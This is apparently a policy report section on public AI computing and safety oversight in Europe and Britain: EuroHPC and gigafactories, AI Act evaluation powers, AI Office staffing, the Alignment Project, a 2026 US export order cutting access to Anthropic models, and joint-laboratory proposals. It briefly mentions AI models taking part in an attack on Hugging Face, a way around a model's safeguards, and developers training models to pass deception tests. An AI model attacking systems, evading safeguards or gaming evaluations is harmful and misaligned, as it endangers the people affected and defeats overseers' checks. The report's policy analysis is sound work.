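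EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine computers suited to AI with staff who help people use them, and 13 smaller "Antennas" that link users to a factory elsewhere. According to slides from EU Space (2026), €2.6 billion has been mobilised for this network, roughly ten times the price of Isambard-AI. The money is meant to pay for 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade, and to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

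Researchers, companies and public bodies in any participating country can apply for computing time through EuroHPC's calls. The Commission planned three tiers of access for companies, depending on the complexity of the project (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI innovators to get three-tiered access to EU-funded supercomputers*). Safety testing fits the legal purpose of the AI supercomputers, since Agence Europe lists testing and evaluating large models among their primary uses.

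The large projects EuroHPC has publicised aim to build models. OpenEuroLLM (2025), which is developing language models for all the Union's official languages, received over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines. That is about a quarter of what Isambard-AI can realistically supply in a year. It would cover 500 training runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining* if all the chips were H100s, but some of the machines have older, slower chips. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC JU (2026) launched a contest that will fund one project to train a frontier model.

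Safety researchers use these machines too. The study on training models to resist jailbreaks ran on MareNostrum 5, one of the four that OpenEuroLLM uses. Its safety evaluations took about 0.01 per cent as many hours as OpenEuroLLM received, and the time may have come from Spain's share of the machine rather than the Union's. One study is little evidence of how much of EuroHPC's capacity goes to safety research. Measuring that would require classifying the awards by subject and adding up their hours.

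### The gigafactories

The Union's next step is a set of much larger sites called AI gigafactories. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). If JUPITER is the baseline, each site would need at least 72,000 to 96,000 processors. EuroHPC plans up to seven gigafactories in at least seven countries.

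Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run the EU's AI gigafactories. The Union and member states will act as an "anchor customer", buying computing time in advance to reduce the risk for private investors. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the public money at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Public bodies will therefore pay for at most a third of the programme, and can only allocate the hours they buy.

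The sites' main purpose is also unclear. The legal definition covers everything from developing very large models to running them for customers, and Hess (2026), a researcher at the think tank interface, concluded in a presentation that there was "no agreement on the purpose". The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says that technology developed there will follow European standards on safety and ethics. This condition applies to what users build and doesn't reserve any capacity for people who study whether models are dangerous.

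None of the gigafactories exists yet. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and an informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU opened the official call on 30 July 2026, with bids due by 12 November. It later extended the deadline to 3 December for one of the call's two lots and to 4 February 2027 for the other, so that member states could finish their budget procedures.

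### The power to examine a model

The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers must document their models. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The amendment left the powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

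The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or require the provider to withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

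Article 92 of the Act covers evaluations. The AI Office can conduct one to check whether a provider complies with the law or to investigate a systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 92* summarises. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. They deal with several of the problems that METR's investigators met at OpenAI:

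| Problem for an outside tester | What the Commission can require |
|---|---|
| The company offers only ordinary queries | Access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, up to everything its own employees can use |
| The tester cannot see or change the model's internals | Access to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs |
| The company limits how fast testers can work | A minimum speed and volume of processing, set in the Commission's decision |
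| Filters or other restrictions obstruct the test | Access free of constraints that would materially impede the evaluation |
| The company could record the questions and train on them | Logging switched off where the integrity of the test requires it |

The rule on processing speed obliges the developer to have enough machines available for the test, so a regulator with this power needs much less hardware of its own to examine a closed model. However, TNW pointed out that the Union's arrangements for independent experts do not settle who pays for the computing. The rule on logging will be hard to enforce unless testers use their access to the hosting machines to check that the company has complied.

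In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. This power would be most useful when a new model turns out to be dangerous shortly before release, but the Commission would already need to have the evidence by then.

So far the AI Office has relied on milder methods. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical "compliance dialogues" with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when talking is not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and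 Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the Union.

Dialogue is cheaper than a formal evaluation and can persuade a company to fix a problem quickly, but it leaves the regulator dependent on what the company reports. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made this objection in an open letter in November. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the Union should build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

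### The scientific panel and its alerts

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The panel's remit includes systemic risks, evaluation methods and model classification, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had criticised the tools used in METR's investigation.

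The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning it can send to the AI Office if members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can then use its investigative powers to request documents or evaluate the model. The panel can also issue an alert about a model that appears to meet the legal criteria for systemic risk but has not been held to the stricter rules.

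The Commission can investigate without an alert, and an alert does not oblige it to impose any penalty. The main benefit of alerts is that people outside the Commission can put a dangerous model on its agenda when officials are busy or reluctant to confront a company. The Commission would find it awkward to ignore a formal warning from 60 experts it chose.

The experts need evidence to write a convincing alert. A third of the members, or 20 people, can ask the Commission to demand documentation from a provider. Members at European universities can also test a model themselves if its weights are open, and they can apply for EuroHPC time to do so. Applying is slow for an urgent warning, and they would compete with researchers from every field. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, but this pay doesn't provide them with GPUs.

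The panel has national quotas. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, it must include at least one expert from each member state and each country of the European Free Trade Association or European Economic Area, with at most three from any one country. At least 80 per cent must come from these countries, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere. The quotas help every government trust the panel, but they may exclude a fourth strong candidate from a country with many AI researchers.

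The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, or select other experts through an open call. It must consider whether these experts share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot choose one. This solves a problem that California's certification law leaves open. The independence criteria may reduce the number of eligible experts, because many experienced testers have worked with AI companies. The Commission would also have to decide whether free credits, like those METR accepts, count as shared resources.

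Companies will still hire their own outside evaluators under the code of practice that most large providers have signed. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited experts to help it set standards for those evaluators' independence and qualifications.

### Staff and contracts

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They are responsible for models from every large developer that sells in the Union. By comparison, Britain's AISI, which had no law to enforce, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

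Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons for the difference. Recent vacancies paid $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be citizens of a member state, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Transformer put the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million AISI started with. These totals may cover different periods, so they only roughly indicate what each body can spend in a year.

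The AI Office may gain more staff in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 new enforcement posts, subject to budget, for lawyers, administrators, and specialists in model evaluation and computing infrastructure. The first contracts last one year and can be extended to six years in total. Even if all the new staff supervised general-purpose models, the office would probably remain well below the 160 such staff by 2030 that the campaign group Pour Demain recommended, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

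The AI Office makes up for part of the shortage by buying expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. As the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out, five lots each cover one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- loss of control
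- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

Contractors for these lots run workshops to work out how harm could occur, build new tests that only the Commission can see, and carry out more complex evaluations on demand. The sixth lot pays for software, methods and cloud support for testing AI agents.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium for the first lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work, including assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the lot on manipulation. Technopolis Group, the consultancy that forecast British demand for AI computing, won the lot on sociotechnical risks.

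The tender is small for the work it covers. If all six contracts last three years, they average about €500,000 a year each, enough for perhaps four or five specialists and little computing. An investigation like METR's, which used $400,000 in credits, would take up most of one contract's annual budget before salaries. The full €9.08 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the public money planned for gigafactories.

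### Testing on the shared machines

Britain guarantees its AI testing body time on public supercomputers, but the EU seems to have made no similar commitment to the AI Office. The tender includes cloud support, which suggests that the AI Office expects to rent capacity for agent tests instead. Renting is reasonable for short bursts of work, and developers have to supply most of the computing for tests of closed models anyway.

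Having its own time on a EuroHPC machine would still make the AI Office less dependent on developers when it tests open-weight models or analyses a company's records. It would also avoid a conflict of interest that comes with renting cloud computing. The largest cloud companies develop or invest in frontier models, so a contractor that rented from one of them might run the Commission's private tests on hardware owned by a company with a stake in the results.

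A useful reservation would be small. Running the open-weight model Kimi K3 all year would take about 60 of JUPITER's GH200 chips, or 0.25 per cent of them. That is about 526,000 GPU-hours, roughly a twentieth of OpenEuroLLM's award. The hours could come from the Union's own share of the machine, so no member state would have to give up time.

Security is the harder problem, because many outside researchers use EuroHPC's machines and the AI Office's tests are useful only if developers can't see them in advance. The office would need a closed section of a machine with its own access controls. The gigafactories will offer secure cloud environments, which might be more suitable. Requiring a section for regulators is cheapest before EuroHPC signs contracts for computing time in 2027.

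The AI Office also has a conflict of interest, because it both promotes and supervises European AI. If the winner of the frontier-model contest succeeds, the Commission will have to judge the risks of a model it funded. Independent experts could make that evaluation more credible if they had the computing power to repeat the developer's tests.

### What pooling gained and cost

European countries have shared the cost of machines that few of them would have built alone. A researcher in a small member state can apply for time on JUPITER, whereas a researcher at a small college in New York has no ordinary way to get time on Empire AI. Pooling also lets the Union make large awards. An award of ten million GPU-hours would occupy all of Empire AI's GPUs for more than two years.

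The main drawback has been delay. EuroHPC expects to select the gigafactories in early 2027 and have them running within 18 months. Even if the later deadline for bids causes no further delay, they would open in about autumn 2028, over three and a half years after the Commission announced them. That is about twice as long as Britain needed for the much smaller Isambard-AI. Most of the public money will come from the Union's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The AI Office's new posts depend partly on the same budget, so a dispute over it could delay both the computers and the hiring of staff who would use them for testing.

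Governments also have a strong reason to bargain over sites. According to EuroHPC, a member state's financial commitment lapses if no gigafactory is chosen on its territory, unless it volunteers to support one elsewhere. This makes it easier to raise money in many countries but harder to concentrate it in one place. A company that wants to train a frontier model would probably prefer one very large site to seven smaller ones. Spreading computing power across sites does little harm to safety testing, because thousands of agent tests can run separately on different machines.

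A shared regulator has fewer of these difficulties. One office can build expertise that 27 national authorities would each struggle to match, and a developer only has to answer one set of requests about a model. The regulator can also threaten to shut a company out of a market of 27 countries, which gives the company much more reason to cooperate than a single small country could.

### Developers outside the Union

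The most capable models come from American companies, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it has its headquarters. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The Union has therefore largely solved, for products on its market, the problem of getting permission that British testers still face.

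Other governments can still prevent the AI Office from testing a model. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not lawfully have shown them to European officials without a licence. The Union could have fined Anthropic or kept the models off its market, but the AI Office still would not have learned whether they were safe. Europe's public computers also depend on American suppliers. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

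A company can also avoid the Act by not offering a model in the Union. European authorities would then have little power over the company, even though people elsewhere could use its model to attack European computers. Withdrawing an open-weight model from the market does even less to protect Europe, because copies remain available on the internet.

The Act is weakest before a model's release because it generally exempts testing at that stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing a New York Times article, reports that this exemption left the attack on Hugging Face in a legal grey area. The Commission could examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale, but its right to demand access to the unreleased model that led the attack is much less certain.

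## Provision across borders: the Alignment Project and proposals for a joint facility

Britain, New York and the European Union mostly reserve their public computers for researchers who live there. The Alignment Project, a fund run by AISI, instead gives money and computing credits to safety researchers anywhere in the world. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for it.

Some researchers want countries to go further and build a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics laboratory that European states founded near Geneva in 1954. Their case grew stronger in June 2026, when a US order cut allied countries off from an American company's two most advanced models. Those countries could not replace the models with their own computers.

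### How the Alignment Project works

British ministers launched the Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the first partners. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined later, and by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million.

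The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and on keeping control of systems that don't. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Unlike NAIRR and AIRR, the fund pays salaries. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) rules out equipment that would mainly be used after the project ends, so a team can't build a lasting cluster with its grant. Teams can request cloud and API credits instead.

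Amazon offered up to £5 million (about $6.7 million) in cloud credits. That would buy about 2.7 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, though Amazon's own prices may be higher. Split equally among the 60 projects in the first round, the credits would give each project 45,000 hours, enough for two training runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. The total is about 7 per cent of what Isambard-AI can realistically supply in a year, but researchers don't have to work in Britain to use the credits.

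### The first round

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The £27 million in funding averages around £450,000 per project, or less in cash if that total includes Amazon's credits. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more.

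The successful projects were in only 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants in at least 34 other countries therefore received nothing, although the fund was open to the whole world. This may reflect where experienced alignment researchers work, since AISI judged teams partly on their record.

Research sponsors, who are AISI staff, reviewed the short first-stage applications, then spent about a month helping the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

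Separating the sponsors from the panel was sensible, because people who have helped write a proposal tend to want it to win. The first stage looks weaker, because the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed only one week between the deadline and the results, and there were 800 applications to review.

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August, the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. The institute does not seem to have explained the change. A research group that wanted to hire people for several years could not have relied on this fund.

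### Company money and independence

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 projects at the average award. The whole fund is tiny beside the trillions going into AI development, and DIGIT, a technology news site, called it a rounding error. But it is slightly larger than the $35 million that NSF awarded for running NAIRR over five years, and all of it goes to alignment research, a field small enough for 60 grants to make a noticeable difference.

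OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money doesn't influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more of the projects that have already passed review. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution, so the company could not have shaped that call. This arrangement is better than the NAIRR pilot's, in which each company decided what its own donation was for.

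The fund's rules protect independence less well than OpenAI's assurance suggests. Each funder may use its own criteria to score applications, and restrictions on publication depend on who is paying. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on. AI companies might therefore obtain the results on favourable terms. That would be welcome for a method that makes models safer, but it could be harmful for a new test of whether a model deceives its users, because a developer could train its models to pass the test.

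One of the advisers who guide the fund's research priorities works at Google DeepMind. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. AISI says it considered conflicts of interest during the assessment, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision to fund LawZero. Good advisers without such ties would be hard to find in such a small field.

A less obvious drawback concerns which questions outsiders study. OpenAI argues that companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams should explore concepts, theory and unusual ideas. The three projects that AISI chose to describe roughly fit this division. LawZero is designing an AI system to be safe from the start. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI. A Stanford group is trying to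 make the outcome of training more predictable.

This work is useful, and some of it may matter more than another test of a current model. But if outsiders concentrate on theory, the companies will do most of the examining of their own best models. That is a reason to spend some of the public money on checking companies' claims about their models. The theoretical work is not evidence that OpenAI steered the fund, because the 60 grants also include other kinds of project and AISI set its research priorities before OpenAI joined.

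On balance, the companies' contributions were worth accepting. They funded many additional projects, and there is no sign that they distorted which ones were chosen. Future rounds could easily reduce that risk by pooling all company money, not letting donors score applications separately, and setting the publication rules before anyone applies.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Cross-border funding is of limited use if a government can cut researchers off from the models they study. The US export order of 12 June 2026 barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly single out foreign users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had released Fable 5 only days earlier, but said the model was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

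The letter gave no detailed reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It said that in the demonstration it had seen, Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also reported that AISI, the US government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before Fable's release. AISI's British testers were later forbidden to use the model.

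The trusted partners that the US government exempted on 26 June were all American companies and agencies, and they received only Mythos 5. When Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations.

Allies had no special protection. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the Union lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Union's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Magazine UK. Britain and the Union lobbied for exemptions. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cited reports that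 the Trump administration would not heed the British request.

The same thing could happen again, possibly for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that legal commentators saw the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or copies of a model's parameters. SC Magazine UK reports that Fable returned with a system for verifying users' nationality. If that system works, a future order could cut off only foreigners. American customers would then have less reason to complain, and the US government would be under less pressure to reverse it.

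Researchers can also lose access without an order. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released the model on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. The company gave no public reason. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

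These reports don't show that AISI has lost its access for good. OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra ahead of release only days before the news about Mythos 5.1. And if a US review came first, it might only delay the British tests rather than prevent them. But even a delay of two or three weeks could push the tests past the release date, when there is less chance to fix any problems they find.

### Why domestic machines did not help

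Isambard-AI and Europe's supercomputers were available throughout June, but Fable and Mythos ran only on computers under Anthropic's control. The public supercomputers therefore made no difference to this problem, and buying ten times as many GPUs would not have helped.

A British copy of the parameters would have helped only if Anthropic had supplied it before the order. The letter required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so even moving an existing copy to a new British user might have needed American permission. No developer is likely to supply one anyway, given what it would lose if somebody stole the copy. Training an equivalent model on the UK's domestic machines would take far too long.

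API credits were no safer, because a team could not have spent them on Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, though it could have used Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Most alignment research can withstand such an interruption. It is much more serious for a tester who has to judge the newest model, or for a study that must run the same experiment on the same model over several months.

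Domestic machines did protect work on open-weight models, because anyone who had downloaded one could keep running it whatever Washington or its developer decided. This protection covers only existing models, since Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could stop its companies from releasing future ones.

### Three plans for a joint laboratory

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries pool capability by region and negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models. Other researchers have proposed joint institutions, which differ greatly in what they would do.

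*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) contains the plan closest to a laboratory purely for safety research. Its "AI Safety Project" would have its own engineers, a large supply of compute, and agreements with leading developers for access to their models. Researchers would study how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected governments such as those of the United States and Britain to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries to join later. They gave no budget. Outside scientists could scrutinise the results, but the laboratory would restrict sensitive information about the models.

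Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a far more drastic arrangement, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of its systems fairly. The consortium's laboratory would be highly secure, and its size would depend on the cost of frontier training, because no other institution could do that training.

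The third plan gives the most specific costs. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It estimated a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, about as much as the public and private money planned for the EU's gigafactories. EU countries would form the core, and close partners such as Britain and Canada would also take part. The laboratory would release results selectively, according to their risk.

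In June 2026, the AI Safety Project would have lost access to Fable and Mythos, because it relies on agreements with developers, and American companies could not have honoured agreements that an American order forbade. The European laboratory would have kept its own models, but they would have been useful substitutes only if the laboratory had caught up with Anthropic. MAGIC would have avoided the problem by abolishing private frontier models, which is much harder than building a laboratory.

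### Who would host it

A site in the United States would be close to the leading companies, whose staff could visit easily. But the June order applied to foreign nationals in the country, so most of the international staff at a joint laboratory in California would have lost access the same afternoon, while their American colleagues might have continued working.

Hosting the laboratory in a neutral country such as Switzerland would protect its staff and building, but not its supply of models. The most advanced chips would also need American export licences. A treaty could address both problems if the United States promised not to cut off the laboratory except under agreed conditions. The negotiated guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend would work similarly.

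The United States would need a reason to sign. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues, according to The Next Web, that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A joint laboratory would raise the same suspicion on a larger scale, and the best way to address it would be to offer the United States practical help. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so the United States could gain from foreign testers' work.

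### How it would keep secrets

CERN is a poor model for a joint AI safety laboratory because its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. An AI safety laboratory could publish a better way of training honest models, but not a reliable method of getting weapons advice out of a model that millions of people use. It would also handle companies' trade secrets, and each additional member country would add people who could leak them or steal a model.

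Ho and colleagues acknowledged that companies might refuse access for this reason. They suggested limiting membership, dividing information between teams, controlling how researchers query the models, and reviewing results internally before release. Such measures are normal in sensitive research and would probably reduce the risk enough for many studies. They also make the laboratory slower and less open, and limiting membership excludes some of the countries that most need its help.

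In the June withdrawal, a single report of a weakness in Fable apparently led one government to cut off all the others. If a joint laboratory found such a weakness, its members would also have to decide whom to tell first. If they told only the developer, it would have time to fix the problem, but governments would not know about a danger to their citizens. Telling every member government at once would spread instructions for an attack. The best rule may be to tell the developer immediately and the member governments after a short fixed period, with an exception for emergencies. The developer's home government could still act on the report under this rule.

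### Whether rivals would join

China develops many of the best open-weight models, so a laboratory without it would have less influence on how people build them. Including China, however, would make it much harder to get access to American models. The European plan would include only close partners. Ho and colleagues would start with the countries most worried about the risks and widen the membership later. MAGIC would need every country capable of frontier training for its ban to work, and the proposal explicitly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

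Scientific cooperation can survive some political conflict, but CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. AI is more directly useful in war than particle physics, so political conflict would more easily disrupt a joint AI laboratory.

Rival countries could cooperate on a narrower task, such as checking each other's promises about chip use. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI and industry form a consortium to develop tools for these checks. The consortium would coordinate hardware testbeds, open to government, industry and non-profit partners, and build a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. The think tank also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. A country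 could then confirm that a rival was keeping an agreement without seeing the rival's research.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on the role that countries other than the United States and China can play, including as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements. That sum would buy fewer than 200 GPUs at the price per GPU estimated for CalCompute, so it will mostly fund ideas and small projects.

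### Whether it would speed up capabilities

NAIRR's computing power is too small to accelerate AI much by itself, but a €30 billion laboratory could. The European plan would add another frontier developer to a race that already worries many safety researchers. Its proponents reply that Europe will have little say over how AI develops unless it can build advanced systems itself, and that a public laboratory can put safety before profit. It might do so in its first years. But governments that had spent €30 billion would want a model that people used, and if the laboratory kept falling behind, it would be tempted to test less.

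It would also need a growing budget to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite evidence that the cost of training leading models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a laboratory that started at the frontier would need four to twelve times as much money for each new model after two years.

MAGIC has a stronger answer in principle, because a laboratory with no competitors could take as long as it needed to make a system safe. That answer depends entirely on the ban, because if one capable country stayed outside, the consortium would face the same pressure to hurry as companies do now. Even a successful ban would leave a single institution in control of the world's most powerful technology, so its members would need a reliable way to stop it from abusing that position.

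A laboratory like the AI Safety Project is the least likely to speed up AI development, because it could study models that others had trained. Ho and colleagues were more worried that it would draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can influence how developers build new systems. Joint appointments would help, though companies might object to sharing staff who know their secrets.

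Such a laboratory would also be far cheaper. At $60,000 each, 10,000 GPUs would cost $600 million, roughly 2 per cent of the European plan's budget. Used 80 per cent of the time, they would supply 70 million GPU-hours a year, about 26 times as many as Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project would buy. That would be plenty for work on open-weight models and for analysing records of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Research on the newest closed models would still need the consent of the developer and its home government.

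## Which level of government should provide it

States, nations and groups of nations have all begun to pay for AI computing power. As a general rule, economists who study fiscal federalism, the division of public tasks and taxes between levels of government, would give a task to the smallest government whose territory covers the people who benefit.

### Matching the funder to those who benefit

Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, argued that the residents of the area that benefits from a public service should decide its budget and pay for it. A town would then provide street lighting, and a nation would provide defence. This principle is usually called fiscal equivalence, after Mancur Olson's *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). Feld, in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, says the aim is for the same group of citizens to receive the benefits,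 pay the costs and make the decisions. If outsiders benefit without paying, the funder has no reason to count their gain and provides too little of the service.

The economist Wallace Oates set out the opposing consideration in 1972. According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, he argued that a central government tends to provide the same service everywhere, even where people want different things, while local governments neglect benefits that cross their borders. Local provision is therefore better when there are no such spillovers. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews a later model in which local provision is also better when spillovers are weak, but central provision is better when they are strong. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), Oates applied the same reasoning to regulation and recommended the lowest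 level of government that covers both the benefits and the costs. He called such recommendations guidelines rather than firm principles.

Published safety research has very large spillovers. Tice and colleagues ran the experiments for *Alignment Pretraining* on a machine in Bristol, but a developer in Seoul can use the findings as easily as one in Britain, without leaving less for anyone else. A government whose territory covered everyone who benefits would have to govern and tax the whole world. No such government exists, so any real funder will be too small by this standard.

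Testing companies' AI systems is different because the tester needs legal authority over the company as well as money. A government has that authority over companies with staff, machines or customers in its territory. The benefits still spread, since developers usually fix a fault for users everywhere. But the burdens, such as delayed releases and perhaps lost jobs, fall mainly where the developer is. States with many developers therefore have a reason to test too little, and states with none can impose rules that mostly burden people elsewhere.

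Some testing is local. If a state agency buys a chatbot to advise residents about welfare payments, testing whether it gets the state's rules right mainly benefits those residents, so the state should pay for the test.

### What a $500 million cluster would have to be worth

Suppose California is considering a $500 million cluster for safety research and counts only the benefit to its own residents. It should build the cluster if its residents' share of the worldwide benefit is worth more than $500 million, which depends on how the benefit is distributed.

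If everyone in the world benefits equally, California's share of the benefit equals its share of world population. It has about 39.5 million of 8.3 billion people, or 0.48 per cent, so the research would have to be worth about $105 billion worldwide. If people benefit in proportion to their income, California's share equals its share of world output, which was roughly $4.2 trillion of $117 trillion in 2025, or 3.6 per cent. The research would then have to be worth about $14 billion. The population share fits research that prevents deaths from an engineered disease, and the output share fits research that prevents economic losses from cyber attacks.

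The table repeats the calculation for other funders, using approximate figures for population and for 2025 output at market exchange rates.

| Funder | Share of world population | Worldwide benefit needed | Share of world output | Worldwide benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | 0.24 per cent | $210 billion | 2.1 per cent | $24 billion |
| California | 0.48 per cent | $105 billion | 3.6 per cent | $14 billion |
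| United Kingdom | 0.84 per cent | $60 billion | 3.4 per cent | $15 billion |
| European Union | 5.4 per cent | $9 billion | 18 per cent | $2.8 billion |
| United States | 4.1 per cent | $12 billion | 26 per cent | $1.9 billion |

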